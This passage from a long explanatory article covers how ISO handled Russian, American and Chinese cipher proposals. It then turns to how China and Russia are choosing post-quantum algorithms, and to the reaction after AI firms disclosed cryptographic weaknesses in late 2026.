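Neither attack is practical, and anyone who has all 2⁶⁴ encryptions under a key can already decrypt any message under that key by looking it up. Both still count as breaks, however, and they appeared while ISO was considering the cipher, which it never added. ISO/IEC 18033-3 (2010) specifies four ciphers with 64-bit blocks (TDEA, MISTY1, CAST-128 and HIGHT) and three with 128-bit blocks (AES, Camellia and SEED).

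In 2015, three Russian cryptographers, including Grigory Marshalko, proposed a variant of GOST with a different key schedule. But the Russian standard revised that year kept the old schedule, so the attacks on GOST also apply to Magma, the standard's version of the cipher.

### Simon and Speck

The NSA published Simon and Speck, two families of block ciphers for small devices, in 2013. A year later, the United States proposed them for ISO/IEC 29192-2, the standard for lightweight block ciphers. In the first round of comments, Russia supported the proposal, while Germany and Norway opposed it.

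The main objection was that the NSA had published no design rationale. Two of the ciphers' designers were also the editors of the ISO draft, and one of them told WG 2 that supplying a rationale wasn't the designers' job. The Dual_EC_DRBG affair also came up, since ISO had adopted that generator in 2005. An NSA expert who had worked on its standardisation called it the "elephant in the room" and said the agency had apologised.

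In 2017 the NSA released what it called a design rationale, but the document's security section mostly cited other people's published work. The NSA said that every version of the ciphers kept a security margin of more than 25 per cent. WG 2's experts checked this against other numbers in the same document. For Simon with a 128-bit block, the NSA's best single path covered 37 rounds, and the agency allowed for 50 per cent more because many paths can add up. That makes 55.5 rounds, or 57.5 with one more at each end. The version with a 128-bit key has 68 rounds, so its margin is about 15 per cent. The NSA then cut the 50 per cent allowance to 25, saying that the first figure had been very conservative, which raised the calculated margin to 29 per cent.

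The NSA's editors refused to say whether the agency had known in 2013 of all the attacks that academics later published, or whether it knew of any others. In a written reply to WG 2, the NSA did attest that it knew of no technique for exploiting either cipher, and that it had certified the versions with 128-bit blocks and 256-bit keys for America's own national security systems.

The national bodies voted three times. The first ballot was 15 to 8 in favour with 26 abstentions, the second 15 to 7 and the third 14 to 8. Excluding abstentions, support was 65, 68 and 64 per cent, close to the two-thirds threshold each time. At WG 2's meeting in Wuhan in April 2018, eight of the 16 countries present voted to cancel the project, four voted to continue it and four abstained. WG 2 said that its experts did not understand the ciphers' security well enough and that the designers had refused to tell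 them more, but that the decision was not a verdict on the ciphers' security.

Seven months later, ISO standardised Simon and Speck after all, for radio tags like those used to track goods, according to the NSA's *SIMON and SPECK New Publication Update*. Those standards, ISO/IEC 29167-21 and 29167-22, come from a different subcommittee, SC 31, so an ISO number doesn't necessarily mean that ISO's cryptographers approved the algorithm. According to Dunkelman, when China failed to get quantum key distribution through WG 2, it also turned to a neighbouring working group, where it proposed a standard for evaluating such equipment.

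### Streebog got in and Kuznyechik didn't

ISO/IEC added the Russian hash function Streebog to its 10118-3 standard in October 2018, even though two papers on the hidden structure of its S-box and a 2014 second-preimage attack on all twelve rounds were already public. Dunkelman says that WG 2, the ISO/IEC working group on cryptography, had not asked for Streebog's full design rationale.

Kuznyechik has the same S-box, and Russia proposed adding it to 18033-3 at about the same time. At a WG 2 meeting in Tel Aviv in April 2019, the Japanese expert Kan Yasuda recalled that the first working draft, in 2017, had contained an empty subsection. The editor had explained that the subsection was meant to describe the S-box and that the conversion to PDF had removed the text. The draft included the S-box by the Wuhan meeting in 2018, where Japan asked how the designers had generated it and was told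 "at random". In a ballot that ended in June 2018, several countries asked where the cipher's parameters came from, and Shishkin and Marshalko wrote their memo in reply.

Perrin had published his formula for the S-box by the time of the Tel Aviv meeting. *Meeting Report for the Discussion on Kuznyechik and Streebog* (Yoshida and Hammell, 2019) records that Denmark, Austria, Britain, the United States, France and Germany all wanted a better explanation or more study. Britain also wanted to look into removing Streebog if the explanation was inadequate. Nobody presented an attack, and Dunkelman, who spoke for Israel, said he didn't think the designers had planted a backdoor.

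Vasily Shishkin answered for Russia that the designers had not known of the S-box's structure and that a pattern matters only if it leads to an attack. He said that Russia used the algorithms for classified information, so it would be "dumb" to put a vulnerability in them. The cryptographer Tanja Lange replied that the United States had recommended Dual_EC_DRBG to its own government too. When France asked whether Russia could replace the S-box, Shishkin said this would be very difficult because Russia and other former Soviet countries had already standardised it. He agreed that the S-box was not the best choice.

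The Russians also complained of a double standard, and here they had a better case. ISO's standards still included the hash function SHA-1, even though researchers had found a real collision for it, and Marshalko named two other mechanisms of unclear origin. He asked when the rules had changed. France conceded that WG 2 had no procedure to "quarantine" a suspect algorithm.

WG 2 agreed on a six-month study led by Shishkin and an Austrian expert, Stephan Krenn. Russia had first suggested asking only whether anyone knew of a real attack. Daniel Bernstein, another cryptographer at the meeting, insisted on also asking how likely such a structure was to arise by chance, a harder question for Russia to answer. In Paris in October 2019, WG 2 cancelled the project. By then, according to Dunkelman, the Russian delegation had argued, among other things, that the objections reflected an anti-Russian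 bias.

ISO/IEC lists the Kuznyechik amendment as "project deleted" on 13 December 2018, ten months before the Paris meeting. This was probably only a change of paperwork, since ISO had merged Kuznyechik and SM4 into a full revision of 18033-3. The draft amendment for China's SM2 has the same label, dated 12 November 2018, and ISO/IEC lists its successor as the new edition of the signature standard, which includes SM2. The revision that replaced the Kuznyechik amendment is now listed as abandoned. The Russians could have tried to revive the project at the next meeting, in April 2020, which was planned for St Petersburg but moved online. ISO confirmed the 2010 edition of 18033-3 on 26 September 2025, so Kuznyechik is still not an ISO standard.

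### How the Chinese algorithms got in

A table from the Institute of Commercial Cryptography Standards gives the ISO standards for all five Chinese algorithms:

| Algorithm | ISO/IEC standard | Year |
|---|---|---|
| SM2, signature only | 14888-3 | 2018 |
| SM3 | 10118-3 | 2018 |
| SM9, signature | 14888-3 | 2018 |
| ZUC | 18033-4, amendment 1 | 2020 |
| SM4 | 18033-3, amendment 1 | 2021 |
| SM9, encryption | 18033-5, amendment 1 | 2021 |
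| SM9, key exchange | 11770-3 | 2021 |

SM4 was delayed because it was in the same project as Kuznyechik. In Tel Aviv, the Chinese delegate Limin Liu accepted a six-month delay but asked for a plan to separate the two ciphers. After the Paris meeting, SM4 went ahead alone. The ballot on the ISO/IEC draft ran from 30 November 2020 to 22 February 2021, and ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Security techniques — Encryption algorithms* (2021) appeared that June. It is Amendment 1 to ISO/IEC 18033-3, and Kuznyechik was supposed to have that amendment number.

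China kept SM4 secret for most of the WAPI dispute, but Dunkelman says the Chinese were later very open about it and supplied all the design documents without being asked. The two votes are not perfectly comparable, because WAPI was a whole security system with an established rival, while 18033-3 is a list that can take another cipher without dropping one. Still, the Chinese state sponsored both proposals, and relations between China and the West had hardly improved by 2021. But by then foreign cryptographers had been attacking the cipher for more than a decade, and its designers had explained it.

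### What decided the cases

| Proposal | Main objection | Attack on the full algorithm? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| WAPI, with SMS4 | closed process, secret cipher | none known | rejected, 2006 |
| GOST 28147-89 | full-round attacks | yes, impractical | never added |
| Simon and Speck | no adequate rationale | none published | cancelled, 2018; adopted for radio tags |
| Streebog | origin of the S-box | yes, impractical | adopted, 2018 |
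| Kuznyechik | origin of the S-box | none published | cancelled, 2019 |
| SM4 | none recorded in Tel Aviv | none published | adopted, 2021 |

None of these decisions was based on a practical attack. GOST is the only refused cipher with a published attack on all its rounds, and Streebog was accepted despite such an attack. Simon, Speck and Kuznyechik were refused because their sponsors could not or would not explain them.

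Timing mattered almost as much. Streebog and Kuznyechik share the disputed S-box, but Streebog was already in a published standard when Perrin's formula appeared, and removing an algorithm is much harder than declining to add one. MISTY1 similarly stayed in ISO's block-cipher standard after the Japanese cryptographer Yosuke Todo published a theoretical attack on the full cipher in 2015, and ISO confirmed that standard ten years later.

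The sponsor's reputation probably decided how much explanation WG 2 wanted. It didn't ask for Streebog's full rationale, but with Dual_EC_DRBG in mind, it pressed the NSA for several years to explain its own designs fully. By the time WG 2 turned to Kuznyechik, its experts were used to asking such questions. The questions may have felt like bias to the Russians, but the same group had cancelled the NSA's project 18 months earlier for much the same reason.

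Politics also played a part, most clearly in the case of WAPI, where large commercial interests were at stake. But countries did not vote in simple blocs. Russia backed the NSA's ciphers at first, and some of the strongest opposition came from American allies.

### What an RFC does and doesn't mean

The Russian algorithms also appear in RFCs, the numbered documents that describe how the internet works, but this usually doesn't mean they have international approval. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) puts its own standards on a "standards track", which requires consensus among its participants. The RFC series also includes informational documents, some of which come from independent authors and don't need the IETF's consent.

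*Multilinear Galois Mode (MGM)* (2021), from the Russian company CryptoPro, is an informational RFC. It describes a way to use Magma or Kuznyechik so that the recipient can detect tampering. According to a note on its first page, it is not on the standards track and was contributed independently of the IETF's process. Its stated purpose is to let others review and use the method. The RFCs for Kuznyechik and Streebog are also informational.

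Registration also doesn't imply endorsement in TLS, the protocol that protects web traffic. A browser and a server must agree on a cipher suite, which is a set of algorithms, and the suite's registered number only ensures that both programs use the same set. RFC 8998, from 2021, defines suites with the Chinese algorithms SM4 and SM3, and its abstract states that the IETF doesn't endorse them. Russian suites for TLS 1.3 followed in 2023 on similar terms.

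Software developers decide for themselves which ciphers to support. OpenSSL, the most widely used cryptographic library, dropped its built-in GOST code in 2016, and Russian users now install a separate module. It added SM2, SM3 and SM4 in 2018. Linux kernel developers added Speck in 2018 but removed it within months. In March 2019, after Perrin had announced his results, one developer asked whether Streebog should be removed on "the same basis", according to a message quoted by Chikunov, but it stayed in the kernel. The standard versions of Chrome and Firefox have not offered the Russian or Chinese cipher suites. Russian and Chinese companies therefore distribute their own browsers, and a website needs to support both the national suites and those in standard browsers to reach everyone.

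### Rules at home

China's domestic rules apply regardless of what foreign browsers support. Under the infrastructure rules in force since August 2025, operators must have their cryptography assessed at least once a year, and a new system that fails cannot go live. When drafting these rules, the State Cryptography Administration explained that a few systems still used algorithms it had not reviewed, and that some operators had accumulated cryptographic products without analysing what they needed.

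Several drafts from 2026 extend or spell out these duties. Mok's *Measures for the Administration of Cybersecurity in the Banking and Insurance Industries* (2026) reports that in July the financial regulator proposed cybersecurity rules that would require operators of critical infrastructure in banking and insurance to focus on managing commercial cryptography. On 20 November, the national cybersecurity standards committee published a draft with technical and management requirements for critical infrastructure generally. ChinaTechNews' *China Seeks Public Comment on National Cryptography Standard for Critical Infrastructure* (2026) reports that the Beijing police used the occasion to remind operators that cryptography is a legal obligation.

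The draft that will probably affect the most foreign companies is a mandatory standard for cryptography in vehicles, which the industry ministry proposed on 21 August. It covers both passenger cars and goods vehicles, according to USITO (2026), an American technology trade group in Beijing. Cars would have to check cryptographically at startup that nobody has tampered with their software. Manufacturers could not use their own algorithms unless these were standardised or officially approved, according to Gasgoo's *Mandatory National Standard on Cryptographic Application in Automobile Opens for Public Comments* (2026). That wording doesn't obviously exclude AES, which is an ISO standard, but much will depend on how the regulator interprets it.

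ISO's approval of SM4 helps China defend its cipher requirements in trade disputes, because World Trade Organization rules call for members to base their technical regulations on international standards where suitable ones exist. In 2004, a foreign government could easily have challenged a requirement to use a secret Chinese cipher, but it would have a weaker case against a requirement to use SM4 today.

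## How are China and Russia choosing post-quantum algorithms?

Both countries will eventually have to replace part of their cipher families. A large quantum computer could break SM2, SM9 and the Russian signature scheme by computing the discrete logarithms that protect them. Block ciphers and hash functions are in less danger. The best known quantum method of searching for an n-bit key takes about 2ⁿᐟ² steps, which is 2¹²⁸ for Kuznyechik's 256-bit key but only 2⁶⁴ for SM4's 128-bit key. Spreading the steps over many machines helps much less than in an ordinary search, so SM4 isn't in urgent danger. Still, because of SM4's shorter key, China has more reason than Russia to look for a new block cipher.

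Nobody has built a quantum computer that can break today's public-key cryptography. States are preparing anyway because an adversary can store encrypted traffic now and decrypt it later, and because replacing algorithms across a country takes many years.

### China's first competition

In August 2018 the Chinese Association for Cryptologic Research, a learned society, announced a national competition for post-quantum signature, public-key encryption and key agreement algorithms. Only Chinese developers could take part, according to *CACR post-quantum competition*, a summary by QApp, a Russian company that sells post-quantum software. Developers had submitted 36 entries by February 2019. In January 2020 the association awarded three first prizes, four second prizes and six third prizes.

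Yuchen Wang (2025), of the Chinese payments company Ant Group, names the top seven in *Post-Quantum Cryptography (PQC) in China and the Development of PQC in Tongsuo*. The first prizes went to the signature scheme Aigis-sig and the encryption schemes Aigis-enc and LAC.PKE, and the second prizes to LAC.KEX, AKCN, Scloud and SIAKE. All use lattices except SIAKE, which relied on isogenies, a kind of map between elliptic curves. In 2022 European cryptographers broke SIAKE by finding a fast way to solve its underlying isogeny problem on an ordinary computer. SIAKE had by then been through a year of expert review and two more years in public view.

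Outsiders learned little about how the judges decided. QApp found only fragments of the competition materials, all in Chinese. But the design documents name their authors. *Aigis* (张, 郁 and colleagues, 2019) lists a designer from the State Key Laboratory of Cryptology first, followed by others from the same laboratory, Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences.

LAC was entered in both the Chinese contest and NIST's own post-quantum contest, which was running at the same time. Zhang presented it at a NIST event in California in August 2019, while the Chinese judges were still considering it (*LAC Round 2 Presentation*, 2019). The Institute of Commercial Cryptography Standards' March 2026 list of current commercial algorithms included none of the Chinese winners.

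### How NGCC works

China's second attempt, NGCC, is open to the whole world. The Institute of Commercial Cryptography Standards, which runs it, wants three types of algorithm: public-key algorithms, hash functions and block ciphers. Its schedule has gone like this so far:

1. On 5 February 2025, the institute launched NGCC and asked for comments on its draft requirements for public-key algorithms and hash functions.
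2. On 9 October 2025, it published the final requirements, together with responses to questions about them, and began to accept proposals of these two types.
3. New proposals closed at the end of April 2026. Teams could update the ones they had submitted until 30 June.
4. The institute then checked whether each proposal met the formal requirements and released the candidates for the first round. China's state television put the number at 119 as of September, as 格隆汇's *央视谈AI破解“抗量子密码* (2026) reports.

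Expert groups will assess the candidates' security, performance and other features over several rounds. The institute has promised a status report after each round and a list of winners at the end, but it hasn't decided how many winners there will be. Winning doesn't guarantee standardization, since the launch announcement says only that finalists "will be considered for standardization". As of March 2026, the institute had not called for block ciphers, so the 119 candidates are presumably all public-key algorithms and hash functions.

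*China likely to have standards for post-quantum crytography in 3 years* (Chen, 2026) reports that Wang Xiaoyun, who led the design of SM3, expects China to have national post-quantum standards in about three years. That would be around 2029, four years after the launch, whereas NIST took about eight years to produce its first set. China can build on what researchers learned in those eight years, but its organisers also encourage new theories and structures, which take longer to study than familiar ones.

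In the Chinese text of its slides, the institute reserves the right to modify the winning algorithms and their implementations. Foreign readers could easily miss this condition, because the English text beside it mentions only the status reports and the list of finalists. The omission could be a careless translation, and standards bodies often have good reasons to change a winner. NIST made changes when it turned Kyber, a scheme for exchanging secret keys, into its standard ML-KEM, but it published a draft for comment and listed the differences from the original. If the Chinese institute changed a winner without giving reasons, years of public analysis might no longer apply to the algorithm that people actually used.

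### What the first reviewers found

Researchers began attacking the candidates almost as soon as they were public. Ivezic (2026), in *NGCC Round 1*, counts 104 public findings in three days. On the first day, an AI-assisted sweep found bugs in the candidates' code, and on the second, other researchers broke five of the designs outright.

A team can often fix a bug in its sample code in an afternoon without changing the algorithm, even if the bug would have exposed users' keys, but a broken design usually has to be withdrawn or changed so much that the analysis has to start again. Anyone can confirm a code bug by running the program, or a practical break by watching the attacker forge a signature or recover a secret key. A theoretical attack that would take, say, 2¹⁰⁰ steps is harder to check because nobody can run it.

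Researchers at Tampere University in Finland and Xi'an Jiaotong-Liverpool University in China have compiled the largest collection of security findings so far. Their report of 30 November lists 556 findings from the first two months, or between four and five per candidate. Chinese AI models helped with 63 of these, including 25 rated critical. A model from the Chinese company Z.AI was involved in 56 of the 63, according to the Reuters story *Chinese AI models help find encryption flaws as global security fears mount* (AsiaOne, 2026). Shanghai AI Laboratory separately announced that its own model had found weaknesses in three proposals and that the laboratory had notified the designers.

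The 63 findings that made the headlines are only 11 per cent of the total. 中华网's *中国大模型揪出数十个新加密标准漏洞 AI展现高效审查能力* (2026) describes the 556 findings as a mixture of mathematical weaknesses and flaws in code, but doesn't give the number of each. The press accounts don't name the candidates involved or explain how the team checked the results. Several findings may concern the same candidate, and a "critical" one may be a serious bug in an otherwise sound algorithm. So we can tell from the totals that people are examining the candidates intensively, but not how many have failed.

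The reviewers also met in person on 28 and 29 November, at a conference in Nanjing hosted by Xi'an Jiaotong-Liverpool University. The conference was mainly about how banks should move to post-quantum algorithms. Xinhua, China's state news agency, calls it the first international conference at which Chinese and foreign experts publicly reviewed NGCC. Markku-Juhani Saarinen, who had fit the Russian S-box into a 95-byte program and now teaches at Tampere, spoke about the security of the candidates' implementations. Other speakers covered signature schemes and how to estimate the security of lattices. NIST's Dustin Moody reported on the American standards.

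Early failures are normal in an open contest. NIST received 82 submissions for its first round, accepted 69 and advanced 26 to the second, according to *Status Report on the First Round of the NIST Post-Quantum Cryptography Standardization* (Alagic, Alperin-Sheriff and colleagues, 2019). Cryptographers had broken several of the 69 within weeks. Some schemes that passed the first round also proved insecure. A team led by Jintai Ding, who now teaches at Xi'an Jiaotong-Liverpool University, found a way to forge signatures for the second-round candidate LUOV in less than 210 minutes. Rainbow, which Ding had co-invented, reached the third round before another researcher broke it in 2022. Bernstein, in *Quantifying risks in cryptographic selection processes*, found high known failure rates among all the first-round entries, among those still unbroken at the end of the round, and among those that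 NIST chose to advance.

### Structured and unstructured lattices

Most of the prize-winning Chinese designs and two of NIST's main standards, ML-KEM and the signature scheme ML-DSA, use lattices. They rely on a problem called learning with errors, in which someone publishes a set of equations that are all slightly wrong. Here is a toy example with two unknowns, where we keep only the remainder after division by 17:

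- 3x + 5y ≈ 5
- 7x + 2y ≈ 2
- 4x + 11y ≈ 7

The secret is x = 2, y = 3, and each right-hand side may be off by 1. If we ignore the errors and solve the first two equations, we get x = 0, y = 1, which is far from the secret and gives 11 instead of 7 in the third equation. With two unknowns, a computer can try all 289 possibilities. With several hundred, no known method is fast enough, even on a quantum computer. The name "lattice" comes from a geometric version of the problem, in which the possible right-hand sides without errors form a regular grid of points in many dimensions, and the attacker has to find the grid point closest to the published point.

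The equations can serve as a public key. To send one bit, the sender adds up a random selection of them, then adds about half the modulus to the right-hand side if the bit is 1. The recipient, who knows x and y, calculates the correct right-hand side and compares it with the one received. A small difference means the bit is 0, and a difference close to half the modulus means it is 1. To anyone who doesn't know x and y, the sum looks like another slightly wrong equation.

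In an unstructured lattice, all the coefficients on the left are independent random numbers. In a structured one, the coefficients come in square blocks, and the first column of a block determines the rest. If the first column of a four-by-four block is a, b, c, d, then the second is −d, a, b, c, the third −c, −d, a, b, and the fourth −b, −c, −d, a. Multiplying by such a block is the same as multiplying two polynomials, which computers can do very quickly. ML-KEM uses blocks of 256 by 256, so 256 numbers determine all 65,536 coefficients in a block.

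Structured keys are smaller because the right-hand sides of their equations take up less space. Neither structured nor unstructured schemes need to send the coefficients, since both parties can generate them from a short random seed. At their lowest security levels, FrodoKEM, the best-known unstructured scheme, publishes 640 × 8 right-hand sides of 15 bits each, while ML-KEM, which is structured, publishes 2 × 256 of 12 bits each. That is 9,600 bytes plus a 16-byte seed for FrodoKEM, and 768 bytes plus a 32-byte seed for ML-KEM. One multiplication by a structured block gives 256 results at once, and each can carry a bit of the message. An unstructured scheme has to compute its results one by one, so it puts more bits into each result and still needs more data.

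The sizes in the table are in bytes and come from Yuchen Wang. A ciphertext here is the message that carries a new secret key from one side to the other.

| Scheme | Lattice | Public key, lowest level | Ciphertext, lowest level | Public key, highest level | Ciphertext, highest level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ML-KEM | structured | 800 | 768 | 1,568 | 1,568 |
| Aigis-enc | structured | 672 | 672 | 1,472 | 1,536 |
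| Scloud+ | unstructured | 7,200 | 5,456 | 18,744 | 16,916 |
| FrodoKEM | unstructured | 9,616 | 9,720 | 21,520 | 21,632 |

Scloud+ is the successor to Scloud, one of the second-prize winners of 2020. Its public keys are 25 per cent shorter than FrodoKEM's at the lowest security level, and it sends and recovers a key about 1.3 times as fast. But its public keys are still 9 to 12 times as long as ML-KEM's. Two governments that exchange keys now and then would hardly notice the roughly 12 kilobytes that each exchange takes. A company that handles billions of web connections a day would notice, because an ML-KEM public key fits into a single internet packet and a Scloud+ key needs at least five.

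Unstructured lattices are harder to use for signatures. Hufu, a Chinese scheme that NIST considered and dropped, has signatures of 2,455 bytes at the lowest security level, about the same as ML-DSA's. But its public key is roughly a megabyte, compared with 1,312 bytes for ML-DSA.

### Wang Xiaoyun's case

Wang Xiaoyun thinks unstructured lattices are worth the extra bytes. She told Reuters in March 2026 that international standards based on algebraic lattices "have some degree of security degradation", and that structureless algorithms basically don't have this problem. The columns of a structured block are shifted copies of each other, and this kind of shift turns one short point of the lattice into another. An attacker may be able to use such symmetries, which unstructured lattices don't have. Her argument got stronger in November 2026, when Anthropic published a theoretical quantum attack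 on some structured-lattice problems. The Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) also says that unstructured systems may offer fewer avenues for attack.

Structured lattices, however, have been a major research target for well over a decade, and nobody has found a practical attack on ML-KEM. Wang is also not a neutral judge, because she is one of the designers of Scloud+. Another designer is Wang Anyu, the Tsinghua University researcher who told state television in December that the algebraic structure behind the main American standards was a security risk. Both could still be right about the risk, though Wang Anyu also said that current systems faced no practical threat.

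All three first-prize winners of 2020 used structured lattices, and of the six lattice key-exchange schemes that Yuchen Wang lists as recent Chinese work, only Scloud+ is unstructured. This doesn't really support Chen's claim that Chinese cryptographers, unlike most of their foreign colleagues, have concentrated on unstructured designs. FrodoKEM, which is also unstructured, came from researchers in Europe and North America. Unstructured lattices are better understood as a cautious choice that some cryptographers in many countries favour. If China standardised an unstructured scheme, foreign governments could judge it against years of work on FrodoKEM.

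Many Chinese companies are building American algorithms into their products instead of waiting for NGCC. According to Yuchen Wang, Chinese makers of post-quantum chips and servers mainly support the NIST standards. Tongsuo, a Chinese version of OpenSSL, offers a key exchange that combines SM2's curve with ML-KEM. If NGCC picks different algorithms, these companies will have to support both sets.

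### Is NGCC as open as NIST's contest?

NGCC is much more open than the 2018 competition, and some of its features seem to follow NIST's example. But NIST's process has been running longer, so we can compare its record only with the Chinese organisers' promises.

| | China, 2018–20 | NGCC | NIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may enter | Chinese developers | anyone | anyone |
| Entries in the first round | 36 | 119 | 69 |
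| Public discussion | little, in Chinese | mailing lists promised | mailing list; relevant comments posted in full |
| Reasons for decisions | fragments published | reports promised after each round | reports published after each round |
| Changes to candidates | unclear | organisers may modify winners | teams revise between rounds; NIST edits the final standard |

On 6 February 2025, Guilin Wang (2025), a researcher with no connection to the institute, reported the launch of NGCC on NIST's public mailing list. John Mattsson, a cryptographer at the Swedish company Ericsson, asked whether NGCC would have public mailing lists, recorded workshops and published evaluation reports, and whether it would publish the comments it received. Nobody in the discussion could tell him, but by March 2026 the institute had promised the mailing lists and the reports.

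Mattsson also criticized the draft for requiring a hash function to have twice as many bits of security against preimage attacks as against collisions. NIST had set the same requirement in its SHA-3 hash function contest, and Mattsson said that people now saw this as a mistake. He also objected that the draft measured attacks only by time and ignored memory. This can make an attack look much easier than it is, since a huge memory is hard to build and search. Knowing which of these suggestions the institute accepted would show how much influence foreign experts have on the process.

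NIST explains its choices in some detail. NIST's *Round 2 Submissions* refers readers to a report on why it chose each of the 26 candidates, and says NIST will post all relevant comments in their entirety. In May 2026, NIST also published a report on its selection of nine signature schemes for the third round of a further contest. NIST's *Nine Candidates Advance to the Third Round of the Additional Digital Signatures* (2026) says that NIST expects the round to last about two years and that the teams can submit updated versions of their schemes.

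Foreigners have also won at NIST. ML-KEM's designers are mostly European, and Yuchen Wang counts Ding, a mathematician at a university in China, among its inventors. Wang also names Ding as a co-inventor of SNOVA and UOV, two of the nine schemes in NIST's third round. Either could make his work an American standard. It would be a good sign for NGCC if foreign teams had a comparable chance of winning there.

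NIST publishes its conclusions but deliberates in private, and it consults the NSA. In 2022, Bernstein went to court to obtain records about the NSA's role in the post-quantum contest. After the Dual_EC_DRBG affair, Chinese officials can reasonably ask what the NSA told NIST, just as American officials can ask who sits in NGCC's expert groups and what they tell the State Cryptography Administration.

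### Russia works through a committee

Russia has not held an open contest like these. Technical Committee 26, the standardisation committee for cryptography, set up a working group on post-quantum algorithms in about 2019. Russian companies and universities draft schemes and discuss them there. The FSB has a strong position in this process because it both designs algorithms and certifies cryptographic products.

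Several of the drafts are named after plants, and they are based on a wide range of mathematical problems:

- **Shipovnik** ("dog rose") is a signature scheme from the company Kryptonit, based on error-correcting codes. The signer proves that they know a secret solution to a decoding problem without revealing it. A cheat can pass one round of the proof with a probability of two-thirds, so it takes about 219 rounds to push the chance of success below 2⁻¹²⁸. This makes the signatures long.
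- **Hypericum** (the Latin name of St John's wort) builds signatures out of a hash function alone, in much the same way as NIST's standard SLH-DSA. It uses Streebog.
- **Kryzhovnik** ("gooseberry") is a signature scheme based on lattices.
- **Forsythia** was a key-agreement scheme based on isogenies. It relied on the same kind of problem as China's SIAKE, and the attack of 2022 broke it too.

Shipovnik and Hypericum are conservative choices. Shipovnik is based on a proof that Jacques Stern published in 1993, and Hypericum needs no new mathematical assumption because it is built only from a hash function. That hash function is Streebog, so the doubts about Streebog and its S-box also apply to Hypericum. But the design works with any good hash function, so a foreign government could replace Streebog with SHA-256 or SM3.

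Outsiders can't easily tell how close any of these schemes is to becoming a national standard, because the committee does much of its work internally. Russian cryptographers present some of the designs at conferences, and the company QApp has released code for Shipovnik and Hypericum. But foreign researchers have had no call for comments like NGCC's, and no prize or deadline, so they have much less reason to spend months attacking a Russian draft.

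Russian industry doesn't automatically trust Chinese designs either. In its summary of the 2018 competition, QApp says it is ready to add Chinese algorithms to its software library if they gain international recognition.

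## Could one state secretly know how to break a cipher that everyone has studied?

Cryptographers who examine a cipher can only publish the attacks they find. An intelligence service with better mathematics could know a faster attack and keep it secret. This differs from a trapdoor, which someone has to plant, so outsiders can look for traces such as unexplained constants or a suspiciously regular S-box. A secretly known weakness leaves no such traces in the design, because the designers did not plant it and may not have known of it themselves.

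The IBM team that designed the American cipher DES in the 1970s discovered differential cryptanalysis, strengthened the cipher's S-boxes against it, and kept the method secret at the request of the NSA, which already knew it. Eli Biham and Adi Shamir rediscovered the method and published it around 1990, and IBM's Don Coppersmith confirmed in 1994 that his team had known of it since 1974.

The American curve P-256 shows why fear of a trapdoor and fear of a secret attack need separate answers. Its unexplained seed made people suspect a trapdoor. TWiT.tv's *How AI Cracked the Mystery of ECDSA Curves* (2026) reports that an internal Anthropic model took less than half an hour to trace the seeds of the American curves to an ordinary random-number generator of the 1990s. This makes a trapdoor less likely but doesn't rule one out. It is not evidence about whether somebody knows a fast way to compute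 discrete logarithms on honestly chosen curves, which became a pressing question in December 2026.

### Four papers on lattices

The month before, rumours had spread for two weeks that an AI had broken a widely used cipher. Some people on social media wrongly named RSA, an older public-key system based on the difficulty of factoring large numbers. On 30 November, Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography with results found by an internal research version of its model Claude. Martin (2026) explains in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* that one paper describes a new quantum attack on the problems behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA, and the other three support the security of lattices.

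The attack is asymptotically faster than earlier ones, which means it is faster for large enough keys. At the key sizes people use, it is much slower. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that an old attack on a key of size n takes 2 to the power 0.3n steps, and a new one takes 2 to the power 1,000 + 0.1n. For n = 500, the old attack takes 2¹⁵⁰ steps and the new one takes 2¹⁰⁵⁰. The new attack is faster only when n is above 5,000.

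The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of cryptographers who saw the papers before publication, estimated that the real attack would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ operations even at the lowest security levels of the two standards. ML-KEM's lowest level is meant to be about as hard to break as a cipher with a 128-bit key. The panel found no new attack for ordinary computers and no better quantum attack on unstructured lattices. It expects researchers to make the attack more efficient, but doesn't know whether it could ever break the standards. Anthropic said the results "lower our long-term confidence in structured lattices".

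Anthropic also released versions of the proofs that a computer can check, so cryptographers in Beijing or Moscow can study this attack as well as anyone in Washington and decide for themselves how much to worry. They can't do that with the discoveries American officials announced two days later.

### A warning that named no algorithm

On 2 December, the White House's cyber office (ONCD), the signals-intelligence agency (NSA) and the civilian cybersecurity agency (CISA) said in a joint statement that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptography currently in use", but that these posed no "immediate and widespread threat". In a separate notice, the NSA called the discoveries a "significant threat" and told operators of classified systems to speed up their move to post-quantum algorithms.

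Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two statements, according to The Korea Herald's *US agency says recent discoveries by AI firms pose 'significant threat'* (2026). They don't necessarily conflict, because an attack that is impractical today could still endanger secrets that must be kept for 20 years. The NSA's notice warned that adversaries were already storing encrypted data to decrypt later.

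*Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* (Paoletto) reports that Amazon, Apple, Google and five other companies backed the call to move faster. One of the eight was the internet company Cloudflare, whose chief executive, Matthew Prince, wrote that it had been briefed and that the matter was "a big deal". The NSA had also briefed Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, so at least one allied government learned more than the public did. The centre's chief technical officer, Ollie Whitehouse, told the Financial Times that "that discovery is new, and that discovery is valid" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*).

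On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) confirmed they were the source. They said their researchers had separately found weaknesses while testing unreleased models, and had promptly told the US government. The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and "have always existed". They don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards and are unrelated to the lattice papers. The companies are withholding their methods and the exact discovery dates. They plan to move their own systems to post-quantum algorithms in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had intended.

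Neither this statement nor those of the American agencies named an algorithm. On 3 December, NIST said that it remained confident in its post-quantum standards and would soon publish a faster timetable for retiring the older ones, but it didn't name an algorithm either. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) points out that this confidence seems to rest on the published lattice research and not on the secret findings. By 7 December, officials still hadn't said which algorithms were affected.

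### Why people suspect elliptic curves

Most outside experts who have named a candidate think the weaknesses concern elliptic curves, especially those of about 256 bits. They have several reasons, but none is conclusive.

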